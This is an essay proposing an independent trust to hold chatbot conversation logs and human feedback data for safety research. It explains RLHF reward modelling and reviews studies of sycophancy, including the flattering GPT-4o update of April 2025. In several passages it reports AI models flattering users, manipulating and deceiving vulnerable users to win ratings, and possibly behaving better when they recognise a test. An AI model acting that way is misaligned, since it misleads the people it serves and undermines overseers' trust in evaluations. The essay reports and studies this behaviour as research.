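# Governing the Human Conversation and Feedback Data Used in AI Alignment Training as a Shared Research Resource

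## What is interaction data, and what would sharing it involve?

Interaction data is the record of people's conversations with AI models and their feedback on the answers. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use some of it for alignment training, which adjusts a model that already writes fluent text to be helpful, truthful and safe. Most of the data stays inside the companies. People have proposed, and sometimes built, independent bodies to manage other sensitive records, such as genetic data, on everyone's behalf, under names like "data trust" and "data commons". A similar institution, independent of the companies, could in principle hold interaction data and let independent safety researchers study it there. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on which data it would hold and what the researchers could do with it.

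### Who produces what

The bulkiest kind is the conversation log, which records everything a user typed and everything the model answered. Users produce logs simply by using the product, and their messages often contain feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) draws on two public collections of logs. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M came out of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Liu and her colleagues labelled the user messages in 109 conversations and found that more than half of those in later turns were reactions to the previous answer. People rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something the answer had left out. Praise was rare, and much of it was for going along with requests the model might well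 have refused. Training a model to seek praise in raw logs would therefore partly train it to comply with such requests.

Users also provide thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click carries a single bit, but when a Claude user clicks, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Few users click, so researchers look for signals that take users no effort. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read models' answers. Adding these signals to a program that predicts people's preferences raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. Interaction data can include even gaze, though that is an extreme case.

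Regenerated and edited answers fall somewhere in between. A user who asks for a second attempt has probably rejected the first, without explaining why. A user who rewrites the answer provides a before-and-after pair, which is much more useful. Programming tools collect similar data on a very large scale. Cursor, which makes a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit and records whether the programmer accepts it. Its suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on the acceptances and rejections, releasing new versions throughout the day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding model.

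Preference comparisons, in which a person judges one model answer to be better than another, are mostly a commercial product. Developers buy them in bulk from firms that recruit and manage raters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts one of the smaller contracts at about $500,000. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia publicly released 40,476 samples, drawing on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and could instead reject both.

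Users supply comparisons too, for instance when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side. Their questions also appear in the paid data. Nvidia's raters judged answers to questions that ordinary people had typed into chatbots, taken from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareGPT. A single comparison can therefore involve both the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger who was paid to judge the replies.

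Some raters also explain their choices in writing; Nvidia asked for 10 to 50 words per judgment. Reasons are harder to collect than clicks, but they are valuable because a choice alone leaves out much of the rater's thinking. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined part of a well-known set of comparisons from Anthropic. When its annotators disagreed, the most common causes were different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjectivity (28%). In other cases both answers were harmful, but the form had no "both are bad" option, so the original raters had to pick one, and the dataset doesn't distinguish those forced picks from considered preferences.

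Models can also do the judging. Developers use this AI feedback because it is cheap, and according to Lambert, the exact mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. An archive of human judgments might therefore cover most of what shapes a model's behaviour, or a fairly small part of it.

### From a click to a changed model

For example, a user might paste in a business plan with a serious flaw and ask for an opinion. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out the flaw. A rater reads both and chooses A. Whatever scale the rater used, developers usually reduce the judgment to three fields: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

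A large pile of such records goes into fitting a reward model, a model whose only output is a score for an answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his book, sets out the usual construction. Developers take a language model, attach a layer that produces a single number, and fit the numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

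P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing because only the difference between scores matters. Each record contributes a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, but about 2.13 when it is 2 points behind, and the adjustment is then much larger.

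Suppose 100 raters judge the two answers and 60 of them prefer the flattering one. The average penalty is smallest when the formula reproduces that 60%, which happens when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The flattering answer then scores about 0.41 points higher, and nothing in the three-field records shows that the extra points came from flattery rather than quality.

The last step is to train the language model against these scores by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT,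 with 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts.

Training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-constant flattery by the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β·r), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. For the business plan, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 for each unit of β. A model that starts at 50–50 between the two answers flatters 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

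Real training only approximates this, and a real model can give far more than two answers. Where raters favour the honest answer, the same arithmetic removes flattery instead. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of test prompts in which the user voiced a mistaken belief. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the likely causes of a flattering ChatGPT update that the company withdrew.

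It therefore matters who gives the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and did not claim to have aligned it to human values in general. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write a prompt and then judge the answers will tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes, so feedback from users might train models to flatter more than feedback from independent raters would. Testing this on real products would require both kinds of data, with each judgment labeled to show who made it.

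A useful deposit would also have to contain much more than the judgments developers keep. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments on each pair and dropped the pair if even those lay far apart, which is reasonable when the aim is a clean training set. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may drift in the same direction, in which case they agree with one another and pass the check. A researcher studying that bias would want the discarded judgments, some record of the working conditions, and the instructions the raters followed. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that labs normally don't release those instructions, and adds that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects them.

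### Trusts, cooperatives, commons and open datasets

If a company no longer has sole control of the data, someone else has to take charge of it. The possible arrangements differ mainly in who holds the data, who decides how it is used, and whom the decision-maker answers to.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who decides on its use | To whom the decider answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustees, or the original holder while trustees exercise the rights over it | Independent trustees | Beneficiaries or a stated purpose, under a legal duty |
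| Data cooperative | An organisation that its members own | The members, directly or through people they appoint | The members |
| Data commons | A defined community, or a body acting for it | The community, under rules its members help to make | The other members of the community |
| Open dataset | Everyone who downloads a copy | The publisher once, by choosing a licence; after that, each user | Nobody, beyond the terms of the licence |

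The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, found several competing meanings of "data trust" in use. ODI's *Defining a data trust* defines it as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". ODI's *A data trust provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data* adds that the steward takes on a fiduciary duty, the strictest obligation of loyalty in law. It gives the example of UK Biobank, a charitable company whose trustees look after genetic data and samples from half a million people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) uses the term only for arrangements under UK trust law, in which individuals hand their data rights to trustees and a court can step in. Data trusts in this narrower sense were still an idea that needed pilots in 2021. The broader sense is more useful for interaction data, because the trustees'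 independence and fiduciary duty matter more than whether the organisation is legally a trust or a charity.

The definitions also differ on whom a trust is for. In *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, the trustee manages pooled resources for the benefit of the trust's members. The ODI's definition includes a wider group of stakeholders. With chatbot conversations, the interests of members and other stakeholders could easily conflict. A user may want nobody to read their chats, while the public might gain a lot from researchers reading them. Trustees who owed a duty only to users could properly refuse access.

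The members of a cooperative own it and have an equal stake in running it. A commons is instead based on shared rules, and its members need not all be the people in the data. In this case they could include users, raters, researchers and even the companies. The idea of a commons owes most to Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources. The Ada Lovelace Institute also describes sharing data through ordinary contracts between organisations, with or without an independent steward. Cooperatives often use such contracts too.

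Open datasets are the simplest option and already exist. Nvidia's comparisons carry a licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a tool that lets people donate their own chats to a collection for the community. But once people have copied an open dataset, nobody can recall it, so no trustee or committee can respond to a privacy problem by tightening access.

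### Data that many people can use, and one company can lock up

Economists sort resources by two properties. A resource is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others out. Fish in the open sea are rival but hard to keep others from taking, which is why fleets overfish them. Interaction data is close to the opposite. Nvidia's team reused WildChat's prompts without leaving less for anyone else, but a company can keep others out by holding its logs on its own servers. Even buyers of data face limits, since Lambert reports that vendors' default contracts often forbid them to release it openly. Because reuse doesn't deplete a dataset, the more likely waste is that only the holder uses records that could help many people.

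Copying can still do harm, even though it leaves the original data intact. A competitor who gets hold of a company's comparisons may catch up with it, and a leaked conversation harms the person who had it. Lambert explains that comparisons work best for training when the answers come from the model under training or a close relative, so last year's comparisons should be worth less to a rival lab. A researcher who wants to know what raters rewarded last year loses much less by waiting. Delaying deposit might therefore protect companies with fairly little loss to research, although it would not help catch a problem in a model that is about to launch.

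### The proposal

Companies that train widely used models would hand control of defined portions of their interaction data to a body that no AI company controls. They would include the rater instructions and model versions, because the data is hard to interpret without them. The body would be a data trust, or a commons-style institution in which users and raters help to make the rules. Approved outside researchers could analyse the data for safety purposes, such as checking whether raters reward flattery or how often users obtain dangerous help. They would most likely work in a secure research environment, a computer system where they can analyse data but cannot take it away.

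The proposal does not include permission to train models, which is separate from permission to do research. Existing terms often combine the two. One sentence on Anthropic's privacy page covers research on feedback, the study of user behaviour and the training of models, and an open licence like Nvidia's allows everyone to do all three. Other data already comes with separate rules for access and use. Anyone can read the judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4 in some public datasets, but OpenAI's terms of use can limit what a business may do with them. As a precaution, Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's side of multi-turn conversations with text from other models.

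Some research on the data involves training a model on it. For example, the obvious way to find out whether a set of comparisons rewards flattery is to fit a reward model to it and look at the scores. A ban on all training would therefore rule out some of the most useful safety research. A better rule would let researchers train models to study the data inside the secure environment but forbid them to take those models out, because a reward model fitted to a company's comparisons probably carries much of their commercial value.

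## How much does this data shape a model's values?

A new institution to look after interaction data is worth creating only if the data has a real effect on how models treat people, such as whether they correct users or flatter them. In one well-documented case, the data seems to have made a very widely used product worse, though the only source on the cause is OpenAI, the company responsible.

### The flattering update of April 2025

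On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people. OpenAI later wrote that it also confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, the company rewrote the model's system prompt in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

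In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback when updating the model. Its longer post-mortem, three days later, said the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an additional reward signal, a score that training tries to increase. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

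Several checks before launch could have caught the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, but none of them measured flattery, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and launched it largely because of their reaction. But that trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the company had just added the same signal to training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people will do well in a trial that counts them. OpenAI has since said that launching was the wrong call and that it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

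ChatGPT users could see the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI could establish its cause. Neither post gives the weight of the thumbs signal, the number of ratings behind it or the detailed results of the user trial. Neither reports an experiment that repeats the training without the thumbs signal to measure how much of the flattery goes away. To run one, an outside team would need the ratings, the other reward signals and the model from just before the update. The episode is therefore good evidence that users' clicks can help push a model towards flattery, but it is little help in estimating how much they contributed.

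### What people's feedback rewards

Researchers already suspected that human feedback rewards agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, documented sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in five AI assistants. According to a summary by Shapira and colleagues, the paper's analysis of human preference comparisons found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

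Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, so the result shows only that this can happen. Auditing feedback for such behavior is still difficult, because an average over all users would hide a problem that affects 2% of them.

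Newer work suggests it is too simple to say that raters like agreement and models therefore learn to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three public datasets: Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic comparisons that Yeh and colleagues re-examined; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. A language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). It also judged whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. On 299 test items, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

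The "gap" below is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
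| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 60–40 split in the business-plan example, which hard training could turn into near-constant flattery. But much of this preference is harmless, because raters should favour agreement when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly supports the idea that raters teach models to flatter.

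That conclusion fits the other two datasets better than it fits Chatbot Arena. In Arena, the widest gap in the main results is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's insistence that he was right to read his partner's messages. Arena voters also leaned further towards agreement when more was at stake (the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points), while in HH-RLHF the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9. So the answer seems to depend a lot on who is judging and what they are asked to do, and a finding from one dataset may not hold for a company's private one.

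Feedback might also reward traits other than flattery. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find these traits in seven datasets without specifying them in advance, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The program converts each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes data using a few recurring features, then reduces each difference to about four features out of a possible 32. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The method then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. On average, predicting the preferred answer from these features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

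In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. When Movva and colleagues looked at the strongest cases, the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and voters had overwhelmingly picked the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests cut an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets like these, and a model trained on both would receive contradictory training about when to refuse.

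Movva and colleagues then tested how much those votes matter. A small reward model trained on the Arena data picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the examples that showed the anti-refusal pattern most strongly, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. This is probably the best evidence in favour of a shared archive. Testing the finished model could have revealed that it was too compliant, but finding and correcting the votes responsible required the individual records. They did not train a chatbot against either version of the reward model, so the effect on an actual assistant is still unknown.

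The records also help correct misreadings. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject in general.

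All these datasets are public, and companies' own feedback may look different. The closest look at that feedback comes from inside Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, or that the user was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

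Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with regret. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users notice it during the conversation. Severe cases are rare, though. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

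### What else shapes a model

Human feedback is one of several things developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that explains how the model should act and why, which the company uses in training. Developers can generate synthetic training data from documents like this. They also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems and code that has to pass a test, where the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Lambert points out that most training of this kind has some notion of a correct answer, and that developers use preferences when there isn't one. A sceptic could reasonably say that an archive of human judgments would document a technique that is becoming less important.

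One result from Anthropic supports the sceptic. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers that scored highest on a reward model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers in either direction. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have suggested an increase. Something else in the reward model's training may have offset the effect of those ratings, but not by enough to reduce the rate.

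Shapira and colleagues also show that training on a biased reward changes behaviour most where the model was undecided before training. In the business-plan example, a model that began by flattering 50% of the time ended up doing so 88% of the time at β = 5. With the same reward gap and β, a model that began at 1% would reach only about 7%. Feedback should therefore have more influence over tone and tact, for example, than over facts the model has already learned firmly.

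Companies describe what goes into training but don't say how much of it is human feedback. OpenAI says that its models first learn from ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for being correct, helpful and safe, for following the company's published rules, and for being liked by users. OpenAI says that the relative weights of these signals shape the result, but it doesn't give the weights. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays "a central role" in the field, but they don't give a figure either.

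Even an exact figure for feedback's share of the training data might mislead, because a small share can have a large influence if it covers situations that the rest of the training leaves open. The thumbs signal was one of several in April 2025, but OpenAI thinks it mattered. Relabelling at most 1,000 votes greatly changed a reward model's safety score. From the evidence, I think human feedback substantially influences candour, deference and refusals, but that nobody outside the companies can say whether it is the main influence.

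Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. But AI judges need instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that those instructions can accidentally reward flattery. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and, without mentioning flattery, asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

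They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge applying each set of criteria, and trained it again with criteria for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases and the second group in 36.9%. The gap is modest, given that the team had picked values likely to produce a gap, but it was still growing when training stopped.

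An archive of only human judgments would miss this, so the proposal should also cover the instructions for AI judges. These instructions would be among the easiest things to share because they needn't contain anything about users. A company could publish them without a secure research environment if it were willing to let competitors read them.

Some flattery comes from what a model is told about the user rather than from its training data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the size of the effect in real products is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need both the conversations and what the product had stored about each user.

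### Which questions need the data?

Researchers can answer many safety questions with nothing more than access to the finished model. Others need records that only the company has.

| Question | Can tests of the finished model answer it? | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model agree with false claims? | Yes, with suitable prompts | None |
| Will it give dangerous help? | Largely | Logs, to see how often users actually obtain it |
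| Does knowing about a user make it more agreeable? | Yes, with invented profiles | Stored profiles and chats, to measure the effect in real use |
| Which traits did raters reward? | No, because different causes can produce the same behaviour | Prompts, both answers, the choice and the rater instructions |
| Whose judgments counted? | No | Pseudonymous rater IDs, some background on raters, and the weight of each source |
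| Which part of training caused a change? | No | All reward signals, AI judges' instructions and successive model versions |
| Does the model behave in ordinary use as it does in tests? | No | Logs of ordinary use |
| How does its behaviour towards one person change over months? | Partly, with recruited volunteers | Conversations linked by user |

To learn which traits raters rewarded, a researcher needs the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, because raters can only express a preference about something that differs between them. Movva and colleagues compared Community Alignment with PRISM, another dataset whose raters were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed much more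 in substance. A dataset may therefore show no preference on a moral question because its raters never saw answers that differed on it.

Rater IDs matter because pooled data hides minority preferences. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but by following individual raters, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% leaned toward paragraphs. The same method could show whether a company's training had overridden a minority's views on something more serious than formatting.

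The table includes a row about ordinary use partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user. Evaluators can try to make their prompts more realistic, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. Logs of real conversations are a more direct check because nobody wrote them as tests.

Tests with fixed prompts also miss changes that build up over repeated use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed four weeks of weekly conversations between 110 volunteers and a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. When volunteers expressed inner distress, the probability that the chatbot would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead. The volunteers may have changed what they disclosed in ways the analysis couldn't detect, but a test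 that starts afresh each time could not have found the pattern.

That study didn't need a company's cooperation, so researchers can clearly learn something from volunteers' data. Such data is less useful for studying rare problems. If a severe problem occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a researcher needs about 100,000 conversations to find 100 examples. Chu and colleagues had 386 conversations from their volunteers. They also used donated chats from two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 of the 553 transcripts met their criteria, and the Character.AI transcripts didn't include the settings that defined each character.

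Even at Anthropic, privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't follow individual people. To look for trends over a year, they had to use conversations that users had rated, because the company keeps unrated ones for less time. Disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had changed, or its users, or only the kind of user who rates conversations. An archive that could settle this would have to link each person's conversations and keep them longer, which would make it more sensitive than the data Anthropic's own team could study.

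## Who holds the data now, and what can outside researchers see?

Anthropic's researchers could start from the company's own logs, but outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish, what users share and what other researchers have collected for release. These sources have improved a lot since 2024, but they still leave out much of what auditors of alignment training would need.

### What the companies keep

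Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared what five chatbot providers tell ordinary users about their conversations. He worked from published policies, help pages and settings screens, so his findings cover what the companies reserve the right to do, which may differ from what they do. The table shows their terms as of February 23, 2026. These terms can change quickly. For example, until September 2025, Anthropic didn't train on ordinary users' chats unless they submitted feedback.

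| Provider | Does it train on ordinary users' chats? | Retention periods it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user turns training off | About 30 days for temporary chats; no separate period for chats that people have reviewed |
| Gemini (Google) | Generally yes, while the user keeps chat history on | Up to 72 hours with history off; up to three years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes them |
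| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the user turns training off | Back-end copies for up to five years with training on, or 30 days with it off; up to two years for chats that safety filters flag |
| Grok (xAI) | Yes, unless the user turns training off | About 30 days for private chats; no separate period for reviewed chats |
| DeepSeek | Its policy allows this, but the default and the way to opt out are unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats |

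All five companies reserve the right to let people read conversations. OpenAI's reviewers include outside contractors, who sign confidentiality agreements. Privacy is a serious reason to restrict access, but it doesn't fully explain why contractors may read chats when independent researchers may not. The difference is partly legal, because contractors work on the company's instructions and researchers would have their own purposes.

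The companies' rules would also affect what they could deposit in an archive. Anthropic's longest-lasting copies come mainly from people who left the setting that allows training on their chats turned on, so a deposit of those copies would underrepresent people who care enough about privacy to turn it off. Google and Anthropic separate reviewed chats from the user's account, which protects the user but makes it hard for researchers to follow one person's chats over months. If companies deposited only training data, business customers would be largely absent, because providers typically don't train on their chats.

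On ChatGPT and Grok, giving a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI or xAI train on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned training off.

Christakis wants companies to offer a "Sealed Mode" for topics such as health, with no training on the conversations, short retention and very little human review. This would protect users much better than a warning label. It would also keep researchers from seeing some of the conversations where a bad answer could do the most harm, unless users could separately agree to share them for research.

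### What the companies publish

Companies publish summaries of how people use their products. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues review the main ones in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI reported that about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, mostly for practical guidance, finding information and writing. Non-work use was growing faster than work use. Anthropic found a similar pattern, but with more coding, and Microsoft studied which occupations could make the most use of chatbots.

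The companies' logs are far larger than any outside collection, and they don't rely on volunteers. But the companies' reports mostly describe users in aggregate. A rise in health questions, for instance, could mean more people are asking one question each or the same people are coming to depend on the chatbot.

The company also chooses what to count. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, describes two ways to produce such reports. A company can take questions from outside experts, such as health officials, and publish the answers. Or it can sort its conversations into groups and publish the most common ones, as Microsoft did with its Copilot chatbot. The second approach can reveal uses nobody thought to ask about, but a rare and serious harm probably won't form a group large enough to be published.

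Google's handling of election questions shows why usage figures matter. After researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions anywhere in the world. This may have prevented a lot of misinformation or cut people off from a mostly useful source. Nicholas points out that nobody can judge which without knowing how many people ask Gemini about elections, and how they ask. Even Google would struggle to answer some questions about how people use chatbots, because a log doesn't show whether someone asking about a disease is ill, curious or testing the chatbot.

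Companies sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic's study of disempowerment, for example, found that users gave above-average ratings to some potentially harmful conversations. But Anthropic decided whether to study that question and whether to publish the answer. A trust would let other people make those decisions too.

Companies disclose far less about training. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a centre that grades AI developers on openness, gives OpenAI one point out of 20 for its disclosures about data, for explaining how websites can block its crawler. OpenAI scored zero for identifying the products whose usage data it trains on, disclosing the instructions it gives to people who produce data, and naming any outside body with direct access to its training data. The assessment covers o3 and o4-mini, which are now old models. A zero also means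 only that OpenAI hasn't disclosed something, so some outsider may have access without the public knowing.

A few researchers see more data by partnering with a company. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, described these partnerships in August 2026 as one-off and time-limited. Researchers need contacts inside the company to request one, and then have to trust that the data they receive is complete. CHT adds that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. This is plausible, but CHT gives no example.

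### What users hand over

Users can share their chats without waiting for the companies. WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot, now covers more than 2.6 million users. Its size is misleading for some purposes because nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues found just 837 users, or about one in 3,200, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. All of them knew that others would see their chats, which may have affected what they typed.

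ShareGPT let people publish ChatGPT conversations they chose, so it probably contains many impressive or funny answers and few dull ones. It is no longer active. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* describes a browser plugin intended to last longer. It collects chats as people have them and waits 24 hours before uploading, so users can delete any they want to keep private. In 2024 the plugin didn't work with closed models such as ChatGPT, which most people were using. Most of ShareLM's conversations come from WildChat, Chatbot Arena and other existing datasets, so adding its total to theirs would count many chats twice.

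Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and asked them to request their histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Participants received $5 for uploading their conversations to the researchers' website and could earn another $7 for a survey, other files, and lists of the chats they had shared and the answers they had rated. Paying all 300 would cost at most $3,600. Half of the participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR doesn't normally apply, so the method probably also depends on OpenAI letting everyone download their chats.

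The participants had used ChatGPT for almost two years on average, so the researchers could see their habits change. The share of conversations in which a participant took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after the release of GPT-4o. The study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so the figures may not apply to typical users. It also relied on GPT-4o to label the conversations. Still, a collection of one-off chats probably could not have revealed the trend.

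However, Karnam and colleagues will not share the data with anyone and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. These promises are sensible, given how private the 300 participants' records are, but another team that wants to check the labels or ask a new question has to recruit and pay its own participants. A trust could keep the same records under the same restrictions and let several teams use them.

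Outside researchers can also get chat data from commercial panels. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used chat histories from Measure Protocol, a data company whose members opt in and are paid. The researchers looked for signs that people were struggling with answers about health and money, such as repeating a request or asking what the chatbot meant. Longer answers were not always harder to follow. Varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests when answers were short, but this association weakened as answers got longer. About 97% of the health and finance conversations were with ChatGPT and the rest were with Gemini, so the study provides little evidence about other products.

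| Collection | Size | How people joined | Main bias | Can other researchers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, latest version | 4.7 million conversations | Free use of a chatbot | Mostly one-time users who expect an audience | Yes |
| ShareGPT | 90,000 published conversations, from over 400,000 collected | Users chose chats to share | Chats that people thought worth showing | Yes |
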